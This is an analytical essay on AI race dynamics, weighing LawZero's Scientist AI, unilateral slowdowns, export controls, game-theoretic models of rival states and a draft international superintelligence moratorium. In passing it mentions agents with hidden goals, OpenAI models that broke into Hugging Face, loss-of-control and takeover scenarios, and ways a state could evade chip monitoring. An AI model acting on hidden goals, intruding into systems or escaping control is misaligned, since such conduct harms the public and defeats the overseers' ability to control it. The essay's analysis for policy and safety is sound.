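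Bengio, Altman and Amodei all described the danger to the UN Security Council already in September 2026. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that the United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance. In his speech, Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt. A nonprofit's forecast would not face quite the same suspicion, but a government that objects to international controls in principle could accept the forecast and still refuse the controls.

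### Why customers and developers may prefer agents

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* sets out the main competitive objection to AI without agency. In the essay, a tool AI gives people information and leaves the action to them. Holden Karnofsky gave the classic example, arguing that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one without trying to make the driver follow it.

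Branwen replies that people would rather be driven somewhere than given directions. Similarly, an investor would prefer a program that makes money to one that gives excellent advice on which shares to buy in the next few microseconds.

People also become a bottleneck as AI improves. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed. A competitor that removes the supervisor can go much faster. Supervisors can also make the results worse. In chess tournaments where people played with computer help, human judgement helped a lot at first. By around 2007, Branwen writes, players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move.

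The essay's less familiar argument is that agents also learn better than tools. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next, so it can learn more from the same data and computing power. Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as intelligent as the best tool, because an agent can always answer questions without acting. The proof assumes that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting does not help.

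If both arguments are right, a world that relies on tools is unstable. Any developer that adds agency gets a more useful and more intelligent product, and the others have to follow. Branwen thinks regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the shift to agents but would not remove the pressure to make it.

The market has so far favored agents, as Branwen expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, likewise argues that AI companies today build agents because customers want them. Any business that could safely hand over a whole task has a reason to prefer an agent to a list of probabilities.

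The argument about learning is weaker. Many of the choices Branwen lists, such as concentrating on the most relevant part of a text, happen inside a computation. Consequence invariance allows these because they involve no reward for changing the world, but it does forbid a system from learning from the effects of its deployed answers.

Nobody knows how much less capable that would make the AI. Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with o1 suggests that reinforcement learning as a whole contributes a lot, perhaps as much as a year's progress at the recent rate. Scientist AI might recover some of this, since the 2026 paper rules out rewards for effects on the world but still allows some forms of trial and error. Pachocki's view that AI gets most of its abilities from learning to predict text is also encouraging for LawZero.

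Branwen's proof also concerns ability, not trustworthiness. A company wants an auditor to be honest as well as intelligent. An agent that can answer any question better than Scientist AI may still be a worse guardrail if its answers serve its own aims. LawZero therefore has its best chance of competing with agents in work where customers are paying for honesty.

### Could it keep up in research?

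Bengio and his coauthors argue that a system does not need goals to produce hypotheses or design good experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Experiment A has a 90% chance of a positive result under one theory and a 10% chance under the other. For experiment B, the chances are 55% and 45%. Whichever result occurs, the likelier theory will have a probability of 90% after experiment A but only 55% after experiment B. The expected information gain is 0.53 bits for A and 0.007 bits for B. Scientist AI only has to supply the probabilities. A simple program can rank the experiments, and a person can decide whether to run one.

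Agents can already carry out the whole research process. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system, presented in *Nature* in March 2026, that takes research from the first idea to a finished paper. One of its papers passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference. A workshop paper is a modest contribution to science, but the system didn't need a person to carry out each step.

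ARIA, a British funding agency, has tested how well an agent called Albert can discover the laws that govern an environment. ARIA's *An AI Scientist benchmark* (2026) describes how Albert divides the work among an explorer, which uses laboratory tools to take the first measurements, a theorist, which proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a director, which picks the most useful hypothesis to test. Scientist AI could do much of the theorist's work and give the director probabilities to guide its choice, but people or separate software would have to operate the tools. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes the potential for massive acceleration when agents like Albert run automated laboratories themselves.

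A model can also contribute without running anything. In a talk on an OpenAI forum, the MIT researcher Gabriel Manso presented a test that turns recent papers into new questions and checks both the answer and the reasoning. GPT-5.5 attempted questions from 260 papers in seven fields and did much better in some, such as quantum physics, than in others, such as general relativity. A model can evidently make some progress toward new results by answering questions. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 with reinforcement learning, so its success does not show that a system without such training would do as well.

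How far Scientist AI would fall behind agents probably depends on the field. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 for ideas and analysis and 40 for experiments. If Scientist AI speeds up the ideas and analysis tenfold, the project takes 46 days. In software research, an agent might speed up the experiments tenfold too and finish in 10 days. In biology, the 40 days might be spent waiting for cells to grow, so the agent would also need 46 days.

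On these assumptions, Scientist AI could compete in much of medicine but would struggle in AI research, where agents can write and run most experiments themselves. At OpenAI, agents already work more hours than the researchers. More hours don't necessarily mean more discoveries, but AI probably also explains much of the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. A laboratory that used only Scientist AI to design safe superintelligence could easily finish after a rival that used agents to build unsafe superintelligence.

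The most useful missing evidence is a direct comparison of Scientist AI with an agent. Researchers could give both the same data, computing power and unsolved problems, and measure how much human time each needs to solve them. LawZero would first have to finish a system capable enough for this test.

### Safer agents and the need for rules

When he announced LawZero, Bengio wrote that he wants to explore how Scientist AI could serve as a foundation for agents without bad intentions, so he is not proposing that the world do without agents forever. LawZero said in July 2026 that it was already researching such agents. In one of its designs, a generator produces ideas and a neutral estimator checks them, which allows for creativity without letting the generator determine what is safe.

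This is a good answer to customers who want whole tasks done. LawZero also partly concedes Branwen's point, because the final product is an agent again. The proof about hidden goals covers only the predictor, so LawZero would need a new safety argument for the agent. The agent would also have to compete with agents that skip the checks.

Bengio and his coauthors wrote in 2025 that "the only solution" to the AI race is global coordination. They did not expect better technology alone to end it, but hoped a safer way to get the benefits of AI would make coordination easier.

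A reward for restraint can change the payoffs in the same way as a penalty for racing. If Scientist AI were worth 1.5 points to developers that held back and nothing to those that raced, it would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. But developers that race can use Scientist AI too, so it would reward restraint only to the extent that it did work for which developers now need agents, such as drug discovery.

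In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that companies are choosing to race and could slow down, but that the world should not count on them to do so. He called for frontier AI licences and compulsory liability insurance. Under his proposals, developers would have to convince independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy, and international agreements would guarantee safe designs.

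Two weeks later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) was less hopeful about governments and doubted that sufficient regulation would come in time. He described LawZero as running its own race and asked safety-minded employees of frontier companies to leave. They can do so without anyone's agreement, but he acknowledged that they have far more information and resources inside the companies. If the most careful people left and the companies easily replaced them, the agents in use could become less safe before LawZero had an alternative.

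Liability insurance could make a guardrail worth buying even for an operator that cares only about profit. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $500 million of damage. The expected cost is $10 million a year, and a guardrail that prevents 95% of the harm saves $9.5 million of that. If the guardrail costs $6 million a year, an operator that has to pay for all the damage will buy it, but one that expects to pay for only a tenth will not, because it would save only $950,000.

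Rules like this could reduce harm more than further improvements to the guardrail would. If they led three of the four remaining developers in the earlier example to install the guardrail, the remaining harm would fall from 43% to 14.5%.

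## A slowdown by one country

A government can slow all its companies at once, so that none falls behind a domestic rival. But American law can't stop Moonshot or Alibaba from training models in China. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, Chinese developers will gain on American ones. How soon they catch up depends on the size of the American lead and on how much Chinese progress relies on American work.

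### Amodei's limit

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for thinking that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China. Chinese projects that pulled ahead would take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. If they escaped disaster, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

On this view, a country that is ahead can use part of its lead to work on safety. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be 18 months ahead.

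The United States now has a much smaller lead to give up in a slowdown. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to compare the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the best publicly available closed models. He found that Kimi was about three months behind on 3 December. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap covers only cybersecurity. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts China's top models several months or more behind overall.

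These estimates compare models that the public can use, but American companies also have stronger ones they have not released. Chinese companies may be holding models back too, since Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes them as increasingly keeping their best models proprietary. The true gap between the two countries could therefore be larger or smaller than three months.

### Spending a three-month lead

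Suppose the United States and China normally advance at the same speed, and the United States leads by three months of progress. If the United States drops to half speed while China continues at normal speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after six months. If China also slows, to three quarters of its normal speed, the lead shrinks by a quarter of a month every month and disappears after twelve months.

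In general, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(*f* − *s*) months, where *s* is American speed and *f* is Chinese speed, both as fractions of normal. For a three-month lead, this gives:

| | China at full speed | China at three quarters | China at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US at half speed | 6 months | 12 months | Indefinitely |
| US stops | 3 months | 4 months | 6 months |

The time gained for safety work is shorter than some of these figures suggest. In six months at half speed, American companies still make three months of progress, so the slowdown delays the frontier by only three months, the same as stopping completely for three months. If China keeps its normal speed, then however much the United States slows down, the delay by the time China catches up equals the American lead, which is Amodei's limit.

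The United States can delay for longer if Chinese progress depends on American models. Let *d* be the share of Chinese speed that rises and falls with American speed. In the twelve-month example, American speed falls by half and Chinese speed by a quarter, so *d* is one half. With a three-month lead, *L*, the longest possible delay is *L*/(1 − *d*), or six months. If *d* were 0.8, the same lead would allow a delay of 15 months.

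### Does China need American models?

*America First*, an essay published after the employees' statement of July 2026, points out a tension between two popular claims. One is that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down. The other is that Chinese companies advance by copying American models. If the second claim is right, a slowdown in the United States alone might also slow China, without a treaty.

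The best-documented form of copying is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe Anthropic's evidence that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its models. DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly called itself ChatGPT. Anthropic also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese labs use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines.

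Chinese companies also learn from what American ones publish or demonstrate. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors now knew that the approach worked and could concentrate on it. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. If American companies stopped making such discoveries, or kept them secret, Chinese researchers would have to find out for themselves which ideas were worth pursuing.

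Chinese companies make discoveries too, which is evidence against strong dependence. *America First* credits them with several techniques that are now central to American models. Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an American official who regards distillation as the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

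The figure of one half is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the share of Chinese progress that comes from American models. *America First* describes its argument as speculative and suggests estimating this share for each new foreign model.

The twelve-month figure also depends on Chinese progress slowing as soon as American progress does. But a follower can keep copying existing models, and may not slow down until it has almost caught up. Suppose the United States stops completely and China continues at full speed until it draws level three months later, then falls to half speed because it has nothing better to copy. A year after the halt began, China is four and a half months ahead, instead of the nine it would have been at full speed. China's dependence on American models has reduced how far the United States falls behind, but the American lead has still lasted only three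 months.

American companies could slow copying by withholding their best models from the public while continuing to develop them. *America First* suggests this might preserve their lead. But it would do little about dangers inside the companies. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, had not been on sale.

### A larger lead in computing power

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because its most important advantage is computing power, of which it has about nine times as much as China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that by the end of 2025 the United States had only about three times as many AI chips as China (14.3 million to 4.6 million), but adds that the gap in computing power is larger.

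Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. If the American company slowed to half speed, it would still advance at 95% of the Chinese company's full speed, so a three-month lead would last five years.

That result doesn't fit recent history well, because if American companies had been moving almost twice as fast, they should be much further ahead by now. Copying probably explains some of the difference, so the advantage in computing power may depend on keeping discoveries secret. Thieves could also quickly eliminate the lead by stealing a model's weights. Parrack thinks a slowdown would give American companies time to improve their security, since none of them is on track to be secure enough to stop a state.

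China could also combine its companies' computing power in one national project. Four companies of the size Parrack describes would together have more computing power than one American company. The American government could respond by pooling resources too, but it would then be organising a race.

Parrack's argument is stronger on the consequences of losing the lead. Even if Chinese models became equally capable, the United States could run about nine times as many copies as China and put several AI defenders against every AI attacker, so China would not immediately be able to dominate the United States.

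A company that slows down may also lose little time overall if it has fewer accidents. Accidents have already forced OpenAI to halt training, and it cancelled a release in September over safety concerns.

### Buying time with export controls

Export controls can slow China directly by restricting its access to American chips and the machines that make them. In the table above, they would move China from the first column towards the last. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that tighter controls, together with measures against distillation, could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. With a 12-month lead, the United States could develop AI at half speed for two years before China caught up, even if China continued at full speed.

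Chinese executives have said that American chip controls hurt their companies. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that money had never been the problem, but bans on advanced chips were. A Tencent executive made a similar complaint in 2025. Their statements are fairly credible, because companies that want American chips have little reason to tell Washington that its restrictions work.

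But American policy has been inconsistent. Around the turn of the year, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Amodei called this a major mistake. Chinese companies also got around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Anthropic said that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia, which was legal because the controls covered chip sales but not remote access.

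The government has since moved to close that gap. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a rule in force since 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would be advancing at half speed. The United States could then halve its own speed and keep its lead over Moonshot.

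One objection is that controls push China to make its own chips and use them more efficiently. Anthropic replies that China was already spending heavily on chipmaking before the controls began, and still can't make advanced chips in large numbers. It cites a projection that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also argues that discovering more efficient methods takes a lot of computing power. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, and the newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence. The production figures support Anthropic's argument for the next year or two, but they are weak evidence about a slowdown that has to last ten years.

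Controls may also make China less willing to cooperate. Anthropic thinks safety talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Bauschard replies that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it is running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

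If the United States restricts China's access to chips and also slows its own companies, it gives at least some evidence that it wants time for safety, but if it keeps racing instead, China has good reason to think it wants dominance. Anthropic made these motives harder to tell apart by presenting a "commanding" American lead as the goal in itself.

### Three models of two states

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch each other and change speed at any moment. Three studies of rival states mostly use simpler games, in which each state chooses once between racing and restraint. The studies reach different conclusions because they assume different things about what happens when only one state holds back.

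*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models a race in which exactly one of two countries will build AGI. The winner gets *A* and the other country gets a smaller benefit, *B*. If both accelerate or neither does, they are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra risk of catastrophe.

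With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, a country can expect:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 6 | 4 − *c* |
| Country accelerates | 8 − *c* | 6 − *c* |

When *c* is below 2, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. When *c* is above 2, holding back is the better choice if the rival does the same, so the game becomes a stag hunt. But a country whose rival accelerates does 2 points better by accelerating too, however large *c* is, because the rival has already caused the full risk and holding back would only reduce the country's chance of winning.

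Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. They also consider a race over many rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. Suppose *c* is 1, so that a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, joint restraint is stable as long as a careful country earns at least 0.11 points more per round than it would by accelerating. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 1 point more. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI still seems distant, and if Parrack is right that accidents make racing less worthwhile.

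Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful about restraint. They assume that the winner of a contest to build superintelligence has a 15% chance of losing control of its system if it raced, and no chance if it paused. The harm from losing control can be many times greater than the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

Their formulas give the cost of disaster above which each country prefers to pause. The figures below assume that the winner takes everything and that capability largely decides who wins:

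| Country | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal countries | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| A leader with an 88% chance of winning an equal contest | Always | Above 1.4 |
| That leader's follower | Above 3.6 | Above 16.4 |

If the loss from disaster is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races. The leader's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%, but the chance of disaster falls from 15% to about 6%. A lone American pause could be rational on these figures, even though it would tempt China to race.

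However, a country that "pauses" in this model can still build superintelligence, and may win the race by doing so carefully. If it stopped entirely, its rival would be certain to win and the chance of disaster would return to 15%. Racing would then be better than stopping alone, however bad a disaster would be, as in the RAND model. Roussel and colleagues have therefore made a better case for one country to develop superintelligence carefully than for it to adopt a moratorium alone.

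The thresholds also depend heavily on how much speed a careful country gives up. If the outcome of the race is twice as uncertain, caution is less of a handicap, and the threshold at which two equal countries would each pause alone falls from 8.9 to 2.2.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite, among other evidence, an executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed in October 2023. But Trump rescinded that order soon after taking office in 2025, so concern among experts and voters does not reliably become policy.

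*Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, contains the simplest of the three games. These are its final payoffs, with country A's first:

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument assumes that country B is less likely to race if country A holds back. They also wrote in 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries.

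The payoffs in the table show how much A's restraint must raise the chance that B holds back for restraint to be A's better choice. Suppose B has a 10% chance of holding back if A races. A then expects 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.2 points from racing. If A holds back, it expects 3 points multiplied by the chance that B does too, so that chance must be above 40% for A to do better than by racing. In this example, American restraint would have to make Chinese restraint more than four times as likely.

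The three studies differ most on what a country gains by holding back alone. Abraham and colleagues say it gains no safety. Roussel and colleagues say it may win the race and build a safer system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it makes its rival less likely to race.

Changing this assumption can reverse the RAND result. Suppose the harm from catastrophe is *c* when both countries accelerate and 20% lower when only one does. Against an accelerating rival, restraint is then worth 4 − 0.8*c* and acceleration is still worth 6 − *c*, so restraint is better when *c* is above 10. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if two accelerating countries caused more risk than one.

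The disagreement is partly about whether the main danger comes from the first country to build superintelligence or whether every country's systems add to it. Researchers could investigate this question.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter national measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects that the ban would cover existing systems.

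Congress could pass the bill without any other country's consent, but its effect would depend on what other countries did. It would immediately remove the risk from new American systems, including those companies would otherwise build because they feared one another. It would also end the American lead sooner than a slowdown to half speed would. If that lead were three months, China would catch up in three months, or in six if its progress fell by half. If a Chinese company then built a superintelligence and lost control of it, Americans would be in danger too.

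An American ban would be easier for China to observe than a company's private decision to slow down, because it would be a public law with penalties. China might still suspect that the American government was continuing the banned work in secret.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks a pause by the United States would be worth the risk as a first step. He wants the country to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. He believes that making the risk from AI very small will take many years, far longer than any American lead. A short pause would use up only part of that lead, while an open-ended ban would need an exception to let the United States resume research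 if China raced.

The bill has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement was a priority for the next Congress. Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reports that Sanders renewed his call for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December. Even if the new Democratic majorities passed a ban, Trump could veto it.

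A ban on recursive self-improvement alone would slow a country's AI companies less than a ban on all advanced development, since they could still improve their models in other ways. But AI now does so much of the research at leading companies that even the narrower ban could slow them considerably.

### Is there a race to lose?

The law professors Arbel and Tokson think American politicians have misunderstood the competition over AI. The space race ended when astronauts reached the Moon, but AI development has no such endpoint. A country could make its lead permanent only by conquering its rival or otherwise preventing it from ever catching up. Otherwise, its discoveries soon spread, and racing ahead may even help the rival by showing it what works.

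Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but questions whether a lead in AI models alone would make China dangerous, since building a fleet of drones also takes minerals, factories and trained engineers. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears that advanced AI will escape human control, yet assumes that the Chinese government could use it as an obedient weapon.

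The contradiction is less serious than Bauschard suggests, because Amodei treats these as alternative outcomes. China might lose control of its AI, or keep control and use it against others. But the more likely a government thinks the first outcome is, the less it should expect to gain by winning.

Defenders of racing reply that a temporary lead can still do lasting damage. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure before anyone else had a comparable tool for defence. Spies who got in during those months might keep their access long after the lead had gone.

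Recursive self-improvement could also make a short lead more valuable. Suppose research doubles in speed once a country's AI reaches a certain level, and the leader gets there three months before its rival. In those three months, the leader makes as much progress as it previously would have in six, so its advantage in capability doubles. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a speedup would last, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. The acceleration at Anthropic since they wrote in May makes the worry harder to dismiss, although it does not show that such gains will continue.

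In Douglas's *AI: Between Two Monsters* (2026), the main objection to Amodei's plan is that the United States would have to hold back before knowing whether China would too. Douglas quotes Mark Zuckerberg's warning that delaying American models by even a month could endanger American leadership, and Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". Defense secretary Pete Hegseth has gone further, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

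Hegseth's comparison is the right one, but the answer depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose a slowdown would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 7% and raise the chance of Chinese military dominance from 5% to 10%. The slowdown would then be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were at least 1.7 times as bad as Chinese dominance. Someone would easily accept that trade if they expected a catastrophe to kill everyone, but not if they expected it to damage computer networks for a few weeks.

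## An international moratorium on superintelligence

A country that slows down alone gains only the time its rivals need to catch up, whereas an agreement among all countries to stop could delay superintelligence for as long as they all kept to it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a full draft of such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They think AI developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds it, and they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely.

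### Who has to join

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The council could act only by consensus. A technical body would run the inspections and adjust the limits, but either country could overrule it.

A moratorium would soon need more members than the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American halt, and that someone else would probably catch up a couple of years after a halt by both countries. They expect American and Chinese influence, backed by sanctions if necessary, to bring in nearly every other country. Members could also buy AI chips, which outsiders generally could not. Taiwan, where most AI chips come from, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

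The draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead. A freeze is easier for the country that is behind to accept, unless it expects to take the lead.

### What the agreement would ban

The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an approved list |
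| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model from before the agreement | Banned |

The ceiling is low, at about a third of the operations DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, released in 2024. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train larger successors. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

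More efficient training would weaken the ceiling, as it would other limits on computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run at the ceiling in four years would match one 81 times larger today. The draft therefore also bans research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips.

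The draft assumed in August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training and let people run the models they had. That assumption is now out of date, because AI systems do a large share of the research at leading companies. A state could obey every limit on training while running thousands of copies of an old model on banned research. The draft says that AI able to automate much of AI development would require more invasive controls on how people run models. An agreement signed now would need those controls from the start.

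### Finding hidden chips

Within 120 days, each country would have to place every large group of AI chips in a declared facility. A group counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Big data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Inspectors would monitor how people used the chips, measure electricity consumption and rerun some of the declared work to check it. They could also require slow connections between chips, since training a model needs much faster connections than running one.

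New chips would be easier to track than old ones because a few companies dominate production. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the machines that print their finest features.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. At the same rate, larger hidden clusters would take:

| Hidden H100s | How easily others would find them | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
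|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Probably quite easily | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |

A country could therefore exceed the ceiling in less than two weeks with a cluster that others might never find. That run alone would only produce a model like those of 2025. A run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster three years, but four years of unrestrained progress in training methods would cut that time to about two weeks. Chip monitoring thus depends on the research ban, which is harder to enforce.

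The draft would enforce the moratorium by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and offering whistleblowers asylum. It estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. But an entirely new approach to AI might need only a handful of researchers and ordinary computers.

Members could also request inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours. The council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries' intelligence agencies would keep monitoring, but neither country could rely on inspectors to resolve its most serious doubts about the other.

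### States that stay out or break the rules

A country outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them, and might face sanctions. If it tried to build superintelligence, members could take what the draft calls protective actions, such as hacking the project, seizing its chips or bombing its data centres. Except in emergencies, these would be a last resort. A member that took such action would have to explain it publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

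The same applies to members that cheat. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. The proposal would make withdrawal harder than it is under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because North Korea left that treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

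These penalties are much more credible against a small country than against the United States or China. If either of those two broke the agreement, only the other would have much chance of stopping it, and trying would risk war between nuclear powers.

### What cheating is worth

A state that cheated successfully could have superintelligence while its rivals complied. Suppose complying is worth 3 points to a state and secretly building superintelligence is worth 10. If other countries detect the project early and stop it, the state gets −2, because it loses its data centres and faces sanctions.

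With a 20% chance of early detection, cheating is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 points, so the state cheats. With an 80% chance, cheating is worth 0.4 points, so the state complies. Cheating and complying are worth the same when the chance of early detection is about 58%.

When states distrust each other, an agreement needs a higher chance of detecting cheating. If a state fears that its rivals are cheating and therefore values compliance at 2 points instead of 3, the break-even chance of detection rises to 67%.

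The length of a secret project matters as much as the quality of the monitoring. If other countries have a 5% chance of noticing a project each month, they will catch 26% of projects that last six months and 71% of those that last two years. In this example, only the shorter project is worth attempting. An agreement can therefore deter cheating by limiting secret projects' access to chips, which slows them down.

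A state could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips to race to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it might succeed quickly, because the draft lets chips remain in use. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might make the attempt take a decade or more, but the world would also lose the permitted uses of AI. A less drastic option is for the United States and China to install switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters.

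### If the first winner ends the game

In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of later punishment can sustain restraint. With the payoffs used at the start, mutual restraint gives each player 3 points in every round. A player who races alone gets 4 points once and 2 in every later round, so a patient player prefers mutual restraint.

Superintelligence could upset this reasoning by giving its first owner a permanent advantage, because nobody could then punish that state for cheating. Suppose a state that cheats has a chance *w* of winning before the others respond. If it wins, it gets 4 points in every round after that. If it fails, every state races and gets 2. A very patient state therefore expects 4*w* + 2(1 − *w*) points a round from cheating and 3 from complying, so it cheats if *w* is above one half.

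Critics of a moratorium add that crossing the decisive threshold in AI would be easier to hide than a nuclear attack, because a country could do it inside a data centre that seemed to be doing permitted work. On the strongest version of this view, no state can ever trust the others to comply, so each should cheat before the others do.

That conclusion assumes the prize is worth having, but a superintelligence that its makers cannot control may destroy them too. Suppose this outcome is worth −10 to the cheat, in the earlier example where complying is worth 3. Cheating is then worth:

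| Chance of early detection | No chance of losing control | 25% chance | 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 |

If the chance of losing control is 40%, cheating is against a government's own interest even if it would go undetected. But this deters only governments that believe the risk is that high. The government most likely to cheat is one that thinks others exaggerate the risk, and it would probably also take the fewest precautions.

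This protection weakens as safety research succeeds. If research during the moratorium cut the chance of losing control from 40% to zero, the value of cheating, with a 50% chance of detection, would rise from 0 to 4. Countries would therefore need their best monitoring towards the end of a moratorium, when they might feel safest relaxing it.

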